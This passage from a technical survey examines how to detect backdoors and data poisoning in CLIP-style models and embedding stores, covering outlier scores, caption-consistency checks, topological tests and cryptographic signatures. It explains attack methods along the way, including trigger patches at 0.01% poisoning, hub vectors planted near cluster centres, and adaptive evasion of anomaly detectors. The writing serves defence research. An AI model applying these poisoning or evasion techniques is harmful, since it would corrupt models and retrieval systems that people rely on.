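Neither of the 2018 methods transfers easily to CLIP, whose training data has captions instead of class labels. Poisoned records can also be much rarer in CLIP's data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, note that attacks on classifiers generally require poisoning 1% to 10% of the data, while earlier researchers had planted a backdoor in CLIP by poisoning 0.01%. They found that this rarity could help the defender.

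CLIP learns to place images with similar content close together. Poisoned images share a strong feature, the trigger, so they tend to cluster away from clean images. Huang and colleagues compare each image with a random batch of the data, which is unlikely to contain many other poisoned images. If the poisoning rate is 0.01% and one image in a batch of 1,024 is poisoned, the chance that the other 1,023 are all clean is 0.9999¹⁰²³, or about 90%. The poisoned image then has a sparse neighbourhood, because its nearest neighbours are clean images some distance away, while a clean image usually has similar ones nearby.

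The embeddings come from a CLIP model that the defender trains on the untrusted data, including the poison. The method depends on this training because the model has to learn the trigger before it will group the poisoned images. An encoder that wasn't trained on those images might place each one near ordinary images of the same subject. The method is therefore better suited to training sets than to retrieval stores, whose encoders are often trained on other data.

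To score an image q, Huang and colleagues find its k nearest neighbours among the image and text embeddings in the batch. Let k-dist(q) be the distance to the k-th of these. A large distance is suspicious, but it may only mean that the image shows an uncommon subject. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) allows for this by comparing the distance with those of the neighbours themselves:

SLOFₖ(q) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o), summed over the k nearest neighbours o.

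Suppose k = 2 and an image is 0.6 from its second-nearest neighbour, while its two nearest neighbours are 0.2 and 0.3 from theirs. The ratios are 3 and 2, so the score is their average, 2.5. An image whose surroundings are as crowded as its neighbours' would score about 1.

Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio to a power:

DAOₖ(q) = (1/k) Σ (k-dist(q) / k-dist(o))^LID(o).

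LID(o), the local intrinsic dimensionality, describes how quickly the number of points around o grows with distance. If the number within distance r grows in proportion to rᵐ, the dimensionality is m. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the number of points, so m = 2. If both neighbours in the example have a dimensionality of 2, the ratios become 9 and 4, and the score rises to 6.5. SLOF implicitly assumes a dimensionality of 1 everywhere.

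### How well the scores worked

Huang and colleagues ran their main tests on CC3M, a web collection from which they could still download 2.3 million image-text pairs. They used k = 16 and batches of 2,048, and tested two image encoders, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The table shows SLOF results for six of their ten attacks. The FPR is measured at a threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned pairs.

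| Attack | AUROC, ResNet-50 | FPR, ResNet-50 | AUROC, ViT | FPR, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small black-and-white patch | 0.9986 | 0.25% | 0.9642 | 22.91% |
| Same patch, truthful captions | 0.9710 | 11.23% | 0.7148 | 79.08% |
| Photographic colour filter | 0.9961 | 0.27% | 0.9771 | 12.77% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 0.9988 | 0.03% | 0.8843 | 62.72% |
| Three triggers with different targets | 0.9874 | 4.36% | 0.8616 | 56.07% |
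| One chosen image, no trigger | 0.9996 | 0.06% | 0.9851 | 5.72% |

Poisoning rates ranged from 0.01% to 0.1%. The truthful-caption attack matters for the image-caption agreement checks in the next section, because the attacker adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention the target, so there may be no mismatch to find. Outlier detection with ResNet-50 still ranked most of these pairs as more anomalous than honest ones, but with a much higher false positive rate than for the ordinary patch.

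Performance depended heavily on the encoder. The researchers suggest using ResNet-50 to clean the data and then training any other encoder on what remains. More elaborate scores weren't always better. Against the faint overlay with ViT, k-dist alone had an FPR of 0.07%, compared with 62.72% for SLOF and 71.68% for DAO. A defender unfamiliar with the attack wouldn't know in advance which score to choose.

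SLOF's performance also depends on the dataset. For the patch attack with ResNet-50, its AUROC was 0.995 on CC12M, a larger collection of the same kind, but 0.937 on another collection, RedCaps.

Against the patch with ResNet-50, the AUROC for SLOF was 1.000 at a poisoning rate of 1% and 0.999 at 5%, but fell to 0.630 at 10%. At 10%, each batch contains enough poisoned images for them to be one another's neighbours, and raising k from 16 to 256 restored the AUROC to almost 1. However, rarity doesn't fully explain these results. At 1%, a batch of 2,048 contains about 20 poisoned images on average, which could fill a list of 16 neighbours, yet detection was still almost perfect.

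Huang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker with control over training, who added a penalty meant to lower the poisoned images' SLOF scores. Detection improved, and the AUROC rose from 0.9986 to 1.000. They argue that evasion is impractical because an attacker would have to make each image look ordinary in every possible random batch. However, they tested only one strategy on one trigger, and they did not try the kind of data that Qi and colleagues used to prevent clusters from forming. The result also does not cover a coordinated group of individually unremarkable documents, which a later section discusses.

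### Fifteen minutes, after training

Scoring all of CC3M took about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs), or about one GPU-hour. Cognitive Distillation, a detector that finds the smallest part of an image needed to produce the same output, took 11.2 hours on the same hardware. But the 15 minutes exclude training the CLIP model that supplies the embeddings, which Huang and colleagues put at roughly 100 GPU-hours. Someone who wants a clean model then has to train again on the filtered data, which roughly doubles the training compute.

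In their main filtering test, the researchers removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained. The success rate of the patch attack fell from 100% to 0%, and that of the colour filter from 78.7% to 9.6%. With three triggers and different targets, it fell from 74.7% to 15.0%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, going from 17.0% to 16.2% for the patch and rising slightly for some other attacks. (These accuracies are low because the model had to sort photos into ImageNet's many classes without training on that task.)

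Removing 10% meant discarding about 230,000 pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, only about 230 of them could have been poisoned. Removing 1% was enough for the patch attack, but a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can't rely on that. The purge reduced accuracy only slightly because many outliers were poor training data anyway, such as "this image is no longer available" placeholders that still had the captions of the missing photos. A store of medical or legal records may contain rare but important items, so losing a tenth of it could be much more harmful.

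### A backdoor that nobody planted

When Huang and colleagues ranked the original CC3M by outlier score and inspected the top of the list, they also found 798 similar images with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These made up about 0.03% of the pairs, three times the poisoning rate at which the patch attack succeeded. Nobody is known to have planted them, but the researchers suspected that these pairs had created a backdoor.

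To test this, they searched for a visual pattern that would move any image's embedding towards the caption's. They ran the search on their own CLIP model and on a public one that the OpenCLIP project had trained on CC12M. When they added the patterns to ImageNet photos, their own model labelled 92.4% of them as birthday cake, and the public model labelled 98.9% that way. As a check, they searched twice for a pattern that would produce "a photo of great white shark", and those patterns succeeded only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time.

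This is good evidence that the models respond unusually strongly to the pattern, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because the birthday-cake search started from an actual birthday-cake image, while the shark searches started from random values. Some of the success may also come from the models correctly recognising the birthday cake added to the photo.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes triggers that work on classifiers nobody has poisoned. Activation clustering could not tell images carrying these triggers from ordinary ones, and it gave many clean sets higher suspicion scores than sets that included triggered images.

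Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this difficulty is fundamental, showing that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the structure of the training data. For example, an attacker could have planted the same 798 birthday cake images with the same caption, and the resulting dataset would be identical to CC3M. A detector that uses only the data would have to give the same answer whether or not the images were planted.

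Every detector of this kind therefore relies on an assumption about how attacks differ from ordinary data. Spectral signatures require the mean of the poisoned records to be far from the mean of the clean ones, and SLOF requires poisoned records to lie in sparser regions than their neighbours. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They derive a detection algorithm with theoretical guarantees from this assumption and report that it works well in practice. The guarantees hold only when the assumption does, and Qi and colleagues have shown that attackers can weaken a trigger's influence during training.

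Whether a backdoor was planted or accidental may not matter to someone who only wants a safer model, because an attacker could exploit either kind just as easily. It matters a great deal to someone investigating tampering. A high outlier score can justify looking into where the birthday-cake images came from, but it can't show that anyone added them to cause harm.

### Vectors in the middle of the store

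Outlier detection can miss records planted near the centre of a store's embeddings. The Black-Hole Attack, the method Li and colleagues use to plant hubs (see the first section), exploits the fact that this centre is nearly empty yet close to almost every embedding.

A single added vector can become the nearest neighbour of many others. Suppose there are 100 vectors of 100 numbers each, with a single 1 in a different position in each vector and zeros elsewhere. Any two are √2, or about 1.41, apart. Their average has 0.01 in every position and is √0.99, or about 0.995, from each of them. A new vector placed at the average therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of all 100, even though none of them was near the centre. Cosine similarity gives the same ranking, since each original vector scores 0.1 with the average and 0 with every other original.

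The same reasoning applies to less tidy data. If n vectors are independent draws from a distribution with total variance m, the average squared distance is (1 − 1/n)m from a vector to the centre and 2m between two vectors. With many dimensions, individual distances stay close to these averages, so almost every vector is closer to the centre than to any other vector, but with few dimensions some vectors are close together by chance. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the effect was nearly absent at 10 dimensions but strong at 1,000 when clusters were small.

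A single centre has less influence in a large store covering many subjects, so the attack uses the centres of thousands of clusters. With planted vectors equal to 1% of the store, at least one appeared in the top ten results for 94.4% of queries on HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia, using the BGE encoder and exact search. An approximate index raised this to 95.3%. Across three collections and three encoders, the lowest figure was 46.2%. Reaching 1% would still require planting about 90,000 records in MS MARCO, a collection of nine million documents. With a different encoder, Contriever, planted vectors filled 77% of the top-ten places on HotpotQA when they equalled 1% of the store, and 41% when they equalled 0.1%.

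A test that flags vectors far from the centre would rank these as the most normal in the store, because they are almost at the centre. SLOF may also miss them. In the example with 100 vectors, the planted one is 0.995 from its second neighbour, while each of its neighbours is 1.41 from its own second neighbour, so its SLOF is about 0.70, below the 1 expected for an ordinary record. Li and colleagues did not test local outlier scores as a defence.

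In tests, a filter that flags vectors too close to a cluster centre caught 98.3% of the planted vectors when the attacker had calculated the centres from the store itself, but only 13.5% when the attacker had estimated them from public collections of questions. The second attacker needs to know which encoder the store uses but not the store's contents. Questions tend to occupy a somewhat different region from documents, so this attacker's vectors are close to likely queries but not at the centres the filter checks.

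Other defences change the embeddings to prevent hubs from forming, or look for hubs directly. One defence that looks for hubs runs searches using a small sample of stored records and counts how often each vector appears in the results. It then removes any vector that appears more than twice as often as the median for vectors that appear at least once. The table shows the results on three collections, with Contriever and exact search, for an attacker who has full access to the store.

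| Defence | Planted share of top-ten results | Recall of correct results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53–77% | — |
| Z-score normalisation | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| Centring and rescaling | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| noHub | 1–47% | 5–11% |
| Counting appearances | 2–7% | 95–96% |

Z-score normalisation, which standardises the numbers in the embeddings, made the attack more effective on all three collections. Subtracting the mean and rescaling each vector to length 1 removed most of the planted results but also a quarter to two-fifths of the correct ones. noHub, which learns new embeddings with fewer hubs, made the search almost useless.

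Counting appearances was by far the best of these. With approximate search it took between 0.6 and 17 seconds, compared with up to seven hours for exact search. However, it largely failed against the attacker who used public questions. On HotpotQA, it reduced planted vectors' share of the top-ten places only from 93.4% to 91.9%. The sampled searches started from stored documents, so they seldom reached vectors placed near questions. Using a log of real queries might work better, but the researchers did not test this.

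Li and colleagues found that re-embedding the whole store with a new model removes the planted vectors, but they considered this too resource-intensive to do often. The recomputation check from the previous section takes fewer resources. Because the attacker chooses the vector first and attaches a text afterwards, the encoder is unlikely to produce the same vector from that text. A store that accepts new records can check each one once, on arrival. Someone who downloads a large collection with ready-made embeddings would have to run the encoder on all of it, which is the work that ready-made embeddings are meant to avoid.

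## The case for checking images against their text

When a record pairs an image with a text, a defender can compare the image with the text to see whether they match. Drift monitoring compares a record with its past and outlier detection compares it with its neighbours, but this check uses only the contents of the record itself. It therefore needs no earlier version of the store, and it works whether an attacker has planted ten false pairs or ten thousand.

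The most common backdoors in paired data depend on a mismatch between the image and its caption, as in the first section's example of a deer with a trigger and a caption about a cat. If the picture showed a real cat, the model could learn to link the caption to the animal and rely less on the trigger. The truthful-caption attack from the previous section is an exception, and a later section covers it and other ways to avoid a mismatch.

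Some attackers can change an image but not its caption. Huang and colleagues note that curators of web-scale datasets typically keep only links to the images, which stay on their original sites. Someone who buys an expired domain can serve a new image at an old address, but the caption in the dataset stays the same. Comparing the image with that caption can expose the swap. It will also flag mismatches that no attacker caused, such as the placeholders for missing photos in CC3M.

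### A threshold on similarity

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) proposed a simple version of this check. They studied CLIP models that search for images by description. In one attack, they paired captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes and added 125 of these pairs, 0.08% of the total, to Flickr-PASCAL, a collection of photos with captions that people wrote to describe them. A model fine-tuned on this data returned an aeroplane among its first five results for 86.4% of new descriptions of sheep, compared with 8.8% of randomly chosen descriptions.

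The researchers' filter drops every image-text pair whose CLIPScore, here the plain cosine similarity, is below a threshold. Clean pairs scored around 0.25 and poisoned ones around 0.15, so they set the threshold at 0.20. When they fine-tuned a model on the filtered data, the first aeroplane appeared 49th on average in searches for sheep, instead of second. In ordinary searches, the right image was among the first ten results 97.0% of the time, compared with 97.1% for a model trained on clean data.

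A defender who doesn't know which pairs are poisoned would find it harder to choose the threshold. Yang and colleagues suggest labelling a random sample by hand, but at a poisoning rate of 0.08%, a sample of 1,000 pairs contains less than one poisoned pair on average. The defender would learn how clean pairs score but almost nothing about how poisoned pairs score.

Web captions are also a harder test, because many match their images only loosely. Chen and colleagues tried one of Yang and colleagues' attacks on CC3M. To catch every poisoned pair with CLIPScore alone, they also had to flag 55% of the clean pairs.

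### Who supplies the encoder

The similarity score is only as trustworthy as the encoder that computes it. Yang and colleagues filtered their data with a public pre-trained CLIP model, separate from the model they were protecting. This separation matters because a model trained on the false pairs learns to place captions about sheep near images of aeroplanes, so it would give those pairs high scores and the filter would keep them. Outlier detection has the opposite requirement, as the previous section explains.

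A defender who has only a model trained on the suspect data could instead look for pairs that match suspiciously well. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a method developed for classifiers, applies this idea by flagging the examples with the lowest training loss, which are the ones the model fits best. In Chen and colleagues' tests on image-caption pairs, its average AUROC was only 0.58. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a pair's loss in CLIP training is noisy, since it also depends on which other pairs are in the same batch.

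Public encoders can have backdoors too, since their developers often train them on unchecked web data. For example, Huang and colleagues found the accidental birthday-cake backdoor in an OpenCLIP model. If a defender used that model as a filter, it would probably give a high score to a photo of a deer that carried the recovered pattern and had a caption about birthday cake. This is an inference, since Huang and colleagues did not test the model as a filter, but the backdoor consists of this kind of false match. The damage would be limited to the triggers and subjects that the encoder had learned, so the same model could still detect a false caption about cats.

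Using two encoders helps only if they don't share a flaw. Huang and colleagues found the same birthday-cake backdoor in two models trained on different collections.

The defender could also try to repair the encoder before using it. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned model on clean pairs from another collection, Visual Genome. Within 50 batches, the share of sheep descriptions that returned an aeroplane in the first ten results fell from 93.6% to 3.2%. But this doesn't work against every attack. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an attack called BadCLIP still succeeded 89.6% of the time against CleanCLIP, another defence that fine-tunes on clean data.

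### Comparing the caption with a prediction

Even with a sound encoder, a fixed threshold ignores the fact that some images match any text weakly. Chen and colleagues' method, CASCADE, allows for this by estimating how well a suitable text would match each image. Let v be the CLIP embedding of an image and c that of its caption. A small network G predicts a text embedding from the image alone:

ĉ = G(v).

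CASCADE then calculates the consistency gap, the difference between how well the prediction and the actual caption match the image:

Δ = |cos(v, ĉ) − cos(v, c)|.

The invented figures in this table show how the gap can improve on a threshold.

| Record | cos(v, ĉ) | cos(v, c) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a helmet, true caption | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Blurred photo of a helmet, true caption | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
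| Clear photo of a deer, caption about a cat | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

A similarity threshold of 0.20 would drop the blurred helmet and keep the deer. The gap is small for both helmets and large for the deer.

The network G comes from ClipCap, an image-captioning system. Its developers trained G together with GPT-2, the language model that writes the captions. The training rewarded correct captions but did not directly reward closeness to CLIP's embeddings of those captions, so the main reason to trust the comparison is that it works in practice. Chen and colleagues got similar results with four other captioning networks.

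Because the formula uses the absolute difference, an untampered caption that fits its image much better than the prediction does will also have a large gap. CASCADE is still vulnerable to a poisoned encoder because G starts from the image embedding. If the encoder places an image of a deer with a trigger near images of cats, G will predict a text about cats and the gap will shrink.

### Sorting the pairs by their gaps

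CASCADE next divides the data using a Gaussian mixture, which describes the distribution of gaps as a sum of K bell curves:

f(Δ) = Σ φᵢ N(Δ | μᵢ, σᵢ²).

Here N is the height of a bell curve with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and φᵢ is its weight. An iterative procedure called expectation–maximisation finds the values that best fit the data. Chen and colleagues used three curves and assumed that the one with the lowest mean consists mostly of honest pairs. The probability that a pair belongs to this curve is the curve's share of the total height at that gap:

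r(Δ) = φₗ N(Δ | μₗ, σₗ²) / f(Δ),

where l denotes the curve with the lowest mean. If that curve contributes 9 units of height at some value of Δ and the other two contribute 1 between them, then r = 0.9. CASCADE accepts a pair as clean if r is above 0.8. It treats the 100 pairs with the largest gaps as poisoned, and leaves all the others undecided.

The gap stage is too strict to use alone. It accepted relatively few clean pairs, so a model trained only on the accepted pairs reached 30.15% accuracy on ImageNet, about half the 59.69% of a model trained on clean data. CASCADE therefore needs another way to find the clean pairs among the undecided ones.

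### Testing the undecided captions

The caption test exploits the fact that attackers usually write false captions from a few templates, such as "a photo of a banana", so the embeddings of these captions lie close together. The captions of the 100 pairs with the largest gaps form a reference set S. For each undecided caption t, CASCADE measures the average distance from this set:

A(t; S) = 1 − (1/|S|) Σ cos(c, c′),

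where c is the embedding of t and the sum runs over the embeddings c′ of the reference captions. A low score means that the caption resembles the presumed false ones.

Conformal prediction turns this score into a p-value without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. CASCADE scores each reference caption against the other 99 and calculates

p = (1 + number of reference captions scoring at least as high as t) / (1 + q),

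where q is the size of the reference set. The defender chooses a level ε, such as 0.05. CASCADE clears a pair as clean if p ≤ ε and flags it as poisoned otherwise.

Suppose there are only four reference captions, with scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20. If an undecided caption scores 0.13, two reference captions score at least as high, so p = 3/5 and CASCADE flags the pair. If another caption scores 0.70, no reference caption scores as high, so p = 1/5. That is the lowest possible value with four references, but it is too high to clear the caption at ε = 0.05. With 100 references, the lowest value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and CASCADE clears a caption at ε = 0.05 when no more than four references score at least as high.

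### Which error the guarantee limits

The p-value comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the reference captions and a poisoned candidate are all random draws from the same distribution, the candidate is equally likely to take any of the q + 1 places in the ranking. It follows that

Pr(p ≤ ε | the pair is poisoned) ≤ ε.

This guarantee limits the chance of missing a poisoned pair but not the chance of a false alarm, so a test that flagged every pair would satisfy it. In anomaly detection, the reference set usually consists of normal data, so the same inequality limits false alarms instead.

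The paper says that with ε = 0.05, at most 5% of poisoned pairs can pass as clean "even in the worst case". That is too strong, because the 5% is an average over all the reference sets that CASCADE might have drawn. With 100 references, the share missed in a particular dataset would typically differ from the average by about two percentage points. The missed pairs could also be enough for an attack to succeed. If 0.5% of a dataset is poisoned, missing 5% of those pairs leaves 0.025% of the dataset poisoned, and Huang and colleagues poisoned 0.01% of a dataset to plant a backdoor that always worked.

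The guarantee also applies only to undecided pairs. In the published algorithm, the caption test can add pairs to the accepted set but can't remove any, so poison accepted by the gap stage stays there. This makes it hard to explain why the BadCLIP attack succeeded 89.27% of the time when Chen and colleagues trained a model only on the pairs accepted by the gap stage, but only 0.26% of the time after the caption test added more pairs. The added clean pairs may have diluted the poison, but the paper doesn't show that dilution could have such a large effect.

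### A reference set of extreme cases

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the scores would stay the same if the candidate swapped places with any reference caption. But CASCADE uses the poisoned pairs with the largest gaps as its references, rather than a random sample of them, so every reference pair has a gap at least as large as any undecided pair's. If an attacker uses several caption templates and one produces larger gaps than the others, captions from that template could fill the reference set. Poisoned captions from the other templates would then seem unusual, receive low p-values and pass as clean more often than ε allows.

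Honest pairs in the reference set cause the opposite problem. Across eight attacks, Chen and colleagues found that between 92% and 98% of the 100 references were really poisoned. Suppose eight of the 100 are honest, and their captions are as far from the false ones as honest captions usually are. To be cleared at ε = 0.05, an honest candidate would have to score higher than at least four of those eight. Only about 56% of honest candidates would do so, and CASCADE would flag the other 44%.

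Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their selection isn't random and describe exchangeability as an idealised condition. They defend it by pointing to the high share of poisoned pairs in the reference set, but a high share doesn't show that those pairs are typical of the poison. Their experiment with contaminated reference sets is more reassuring. When they filled 80% of a set of 50 with clean captions, the AUROC was still between 0.88 and 0.92. However, the AUROC measures only how well the method ranks pairs, so the result doesn't show that the guarantee holds at a chosen ε.

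CASCADE always selects 100 suspects, even from a store that nobody has poisoned. In a clean web collection, these would probably include dead links and other faulty pairs. If the suspects' captions were typical of those in the undecided pairs, the test would flag about 95% of the undecided pairs at ε = 0.05. Chen and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 0.3% to 10%, so their experiments don't show how CASCADE behaves on clean data.

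### Results on CC3M

Chen and colleagues compared CASCADE with other methods on CC3M, using nine attacks that each poisoned 0.5% of the pairs. The table shows averages across the attacks. The outlier score is DAO, which the previous section explains.

| Method | FPR at 100% recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ABL | 80.30% | 0.581 |
| CLIPScore | 45.84% | 0.961 |
| Outlier score (DAO) | 7.85% | 0.929 |
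| CASCADE | 5.79% | 0.987 |

CLIPScore had a higher AUROC than the outlier score but a far higher false positive rate. It ranked most poisoned pairs as more suspicious than most honest ones, but it ranked a few so low that catching them meant flagging almost half the data. CASCADE largely removed this problem, with a false positive rate of 5.79%. A later section calculates how many false alarms that rate would produce in practice.

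CASCADE's lead over the outlier score is smaller, and the figures for the outlier score are doubtful. An FPR of 3.33% at 100% recall means that every poisoned pair scores higher than 96.67% of the honest ones, so the AUROC must be at least 0.9667. However, the paper reports that FPR with an AUROC of 0.8450 for an attack that overlays a faint picture, and the figures for another attack have the same problem. At least one of the two figures for each attack must be wrong, but CASCADE would stay ahead on both averages whichever one was corrected.

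Chen and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, and their results may understate how well the outlier score can perform. Huang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.9988 for DAO against a faint overlay with the same type of image encoder. They trained their models from scratch and reached about 17% accuracy on ImageNet, while Chen and colleagues' models reached almost 60% and probably started from a pre-trained CLIP. This choice affects an outlier score, which needs a model that has learned the trigger well.

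The next table shows results for the models Chen and colleagues trained on the filtered data. Accuracy is the share of ordinary ImageNet photos the model classified correctly. Attack success is the share of triggered photos it assigned to the attacker's chosen class, excluding photos that belonged to that class.

| Training data | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59.69% | — |
| Poisoned, unfiltered | 58.90% | 80.37% |
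| Filtered by outlier score | 56.07% | 3.71% |
| Accepted by CASCADE's gap stage alone | 30.15% | 14.00% |
| Filtered by full CASCADE | 58.17% | 0.12% |

CASCADE almost eliminated the attacks, and its accuracy was only 1.5 percentage points lower than with clean data. On six other image collections, it averaged 66.1% accuracy, against 72.0% for the original CLIP. That gap doesn't measure the effect of filtering alone, because training on CC3M could have lowered accuracy even without a filter.

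Detection took about 12 minutes. Unlike the outlier method, CASCADE doesn't require the defender to train a model on the suspect data. It also doesn't depend on poisoned pairs being rare, since having more of them doesn't make a false caption fit its image any better. At a poisoning rate of 10%, where the outlier score with its usual settings did badly, CASCADE's AUROC was between 0.968 and 0.981 on eight attacks.

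The caption test still worked when Chen and colleagues used bananas, aeroplanes and volcanoes as targets in the same dataset, even though the reference set then contained captions on different subjects. The average AUROC was 0.990. The AUROC fell to between 0.94 and 0.96 when they designed attacks to evade both stages, which a later section discusses.

The false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across the data. If an attacker's captions are about bananas, honest captions about bananas will also be close to the reference set, and CASCADE will keep those pairs only if the gap stage has already accepted them. A defender could lose many of the honest examples that would teach the model what a banana looks like. Defenders should check what the filter removed before training on the rest.

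### The shape of a batch

CASCADE classifies individual pairs. *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments* (Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues, 2025) instead compares whole batches of images with a set of texts, using persistent homology, a branch of mathematics that describes the shape of a cloud of points.

The method links points that lie within a certain distance of each other and gradually increases that distance. At first every point is a separate cluster, and the clusters merge as the distance grows. Loops and cavities also appear and later fill in. If a feature appears at distance b and disappears at distance d, it persists for d − b. The total persistence of a cloud X, for features of dimension i, is

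Persᵢ(X) = Σ (d − b)^α,

where α sets how much weight long-lasting features receive. Clusters have dimension 0, loops 1 and cavities 2. The topological loss adds up the differences between the image points X and the text points Y:

L(X, Y) = Σᵢ |Persᵢ(X) − Persᵢ(Y)|.

With α = 1, the total persistence of the clusters equals the total length of the shortest set of lines that connects all the points. Suppose that three image points lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and three text points at 0, 1 and 2. The total length is 3 for the image points and 2 for the text points, so the loss is 3 − 2 = 1. If an attack moves the image points to 0, 2 and 5, their total length becomes 5 and the loss rises to 5 − 2 = 3.

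Vu and colleagues tested this on CLIP and on BLIP, another family of models that place images and text in a shared space. They changed the pixels of photos slightly so that the models chose the wrong label, then gradually replaced the original photos in a batch with the altered ones. The loss rose steadily in nearly all their experiments. They suggest that an attack moves an image far enough to change its label but not fully in among ordinary images with the new label, so the points become more scattered. A second topological measure rose with some combinations of model and dataset and fell with others, which makes it harder to interpret.

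The researchers built a detector by calculating how much each image contributed to the loss and adding this information to a maximum mean discrepancy test, the kind of comparison used earlier to detect drift. They tested batches of 50 or 100 images and aimed for a false alarm rate of 5%. The table shows how much the topological information improved detection over an earlier test of the same kind, for one standard attack at two strengths.

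| Model | Gain, weaker changes | Gain, stronger changes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 3.6 points | 14.3 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.6 points | 8.2 points |
| BLIP ViT-B/14 | 1.5 points | 0 |
| BLIP ViT-B/129 | 16.7 points | 0 |

The two zeros occur because the earlier test already detected every altered batch. In the paper, the best version had only a slight advantage on CIFAR-10, and the version based on the second topological measure was comparable to earlier methods on ImageNet. These results support a more modest claim than the one in a press release from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the researchers work. The release calls the results "unequivocal" and claims that the approach consistently and significantly outperformed existing defences.

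This work concerns images altered to fool a model in use (covered in a later section), not stored images with false captions. The topological loss also does not depend on which text belongs to which image. If an attacker swapped the captions of two records, both clouds would keep the same points and the loss would not change, although comparing each image with its caption might catch both errors.

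The final tests also compared entirely clean batches with entirely altered ones. If 0.5% of a store is poisoned, a random batch of 100 pairs has only a 39% chance of containing any poisoned pair, and a batch that does usually contains just one. A batch test would be more useful for a large delivery from a single supplier, where most of the records might be bad. The defender would still need a record-level check to identify the bad records.

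### Sound, thermal images and medical scans

A defender can make the same comparison for any two media whose encoders share an embedding space. ImageBind covers several media, including sound and thermal images, and AudioCLIP covers images, text and sound. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) shows that these models are also vulnerable to an attack that alters an input in one medium so that its embedding aligns with that of an unrelated input in another. The attack worked on ImageBind, AudioCLIP and Amazon's proprietary Titan embeddings, and caused errors in tasks such as searching for sounds and classifying thermal images. A high similarity score between a recording and its description therefore does not prove that the description is true.

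To apply CASCADE to sound and video, a defender would need suitable encoders and a network that predicts the embedding of one from the other. Chen and colleagues note that even captions in several languages may require a new prediction network. Sound and video can also mismatch without tampering, such as when speech is dubbed or music is added to a film.

The caption test would probably have more trouble with medical scans and their reports. It works on web data because genuine captions vary widely while false ones resemble one another. Genuine radiology reports often repeat standard phrases, so they would form tight clusters too. The gap stage might also miss a change from "no fracture" to "fracture", much like the deleted "not" in the helmet's description. A defender would have to measure both effects on real reports before relying on the method.

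## The case for signatures and provenance instead of statistics

A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint that a program calculates from a record's exact text. Even an edit that barely moves the record's embedding, such as deleting "not" in the helmet example, changes the hash completely. Some security researchers therefore argue that defenders should use cryptography to prove unauthorised changes instead of inferring them from how unusual a record looks. The owner of a store would hash every record on arrival, sign the hash, and reject any record that later failed to match it.

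### Changes that anomaly detectors miss

Part of the argument is that statistical detectors sometimes fail. In *VectorSmuggle*, Jascha Wanger tested two common ones on altered vectors. An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts through the data separate a point from the rest, and a one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around clean data. For every edit that shifted the vectors' distribution and lowered their cosine similarity to the originals below 0.95, at least one detector reached an AUROC of 0.85 or more.

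Other edits changed the vectors but left their distribution almost intact, and on these the detectors performed no better than chance. Their AUROCs were between 0.496 and 0.508 on four additional encoders, and 0.500 on two public collections with more than 26,000 texts between them. Heavier edits of the same kind were detectable on real embeddings, so the detectors mainly miss light ones. Wanger also simulated an adaptive attacker who could inspect the detectors. Both AUROCs fell almost to zero, meaning nearly all the altered vectors looked more normal than the clean ones, while their cosine similarity to the originals stayed above 0.99.

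These are general-purpose detectors, so the results don't show how local outlier scores or caption checks would perform. But text checks can fail too. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried to detect updates that silently changed a fact, using a small language-inference model, which predicts whether one text contradicts another. Its AUROC was 0.18, far worse than guessing, because it scored a near-copy with one changed fact as consistent with the original. A test for near-duplicates reached 0.998, but an attacker could defeat it by paraphrasing the whole passage, whereas a hash would detect both the changed fact and the paraphrase.

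### Hashes and digital signatures

The hash function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Some inputs must share a hash, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. If a record still matches a trusted hash, the defender can treat it as unchanged. The defender doesn't have to choose a threshold, and the check works regardless of the size of the edit.

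A hash alone doesn't stop an attacker who can also overwrite the saved hash. With a digital signature, the owner signs the hash using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. An attacker who changes both the record and its hash would still need the private key to sign the new version, so the owner has to keep that key away from the database.

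Signing records one at a time leaves a gap. If an attacker deletes the helmet's record along with its signature, every remaining signature is still valid. A Merkle tree closes this gap by combining all the records' hashes into one. *A forgery attack on the Block.co blockchain-based digital credential certification system* (2026) describes the method, which hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. For four records with hashes h₁ to h₄,

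root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)).

Changing, adding or deleting a record changes the root, so one signature on the root can protect the whole store. A verifier can check a single record without the others. For the first record, it needs only the root, h₂ and H(h₃, h₄). In a store of 100,000 records, it needs at most 17 hashes besides the root.

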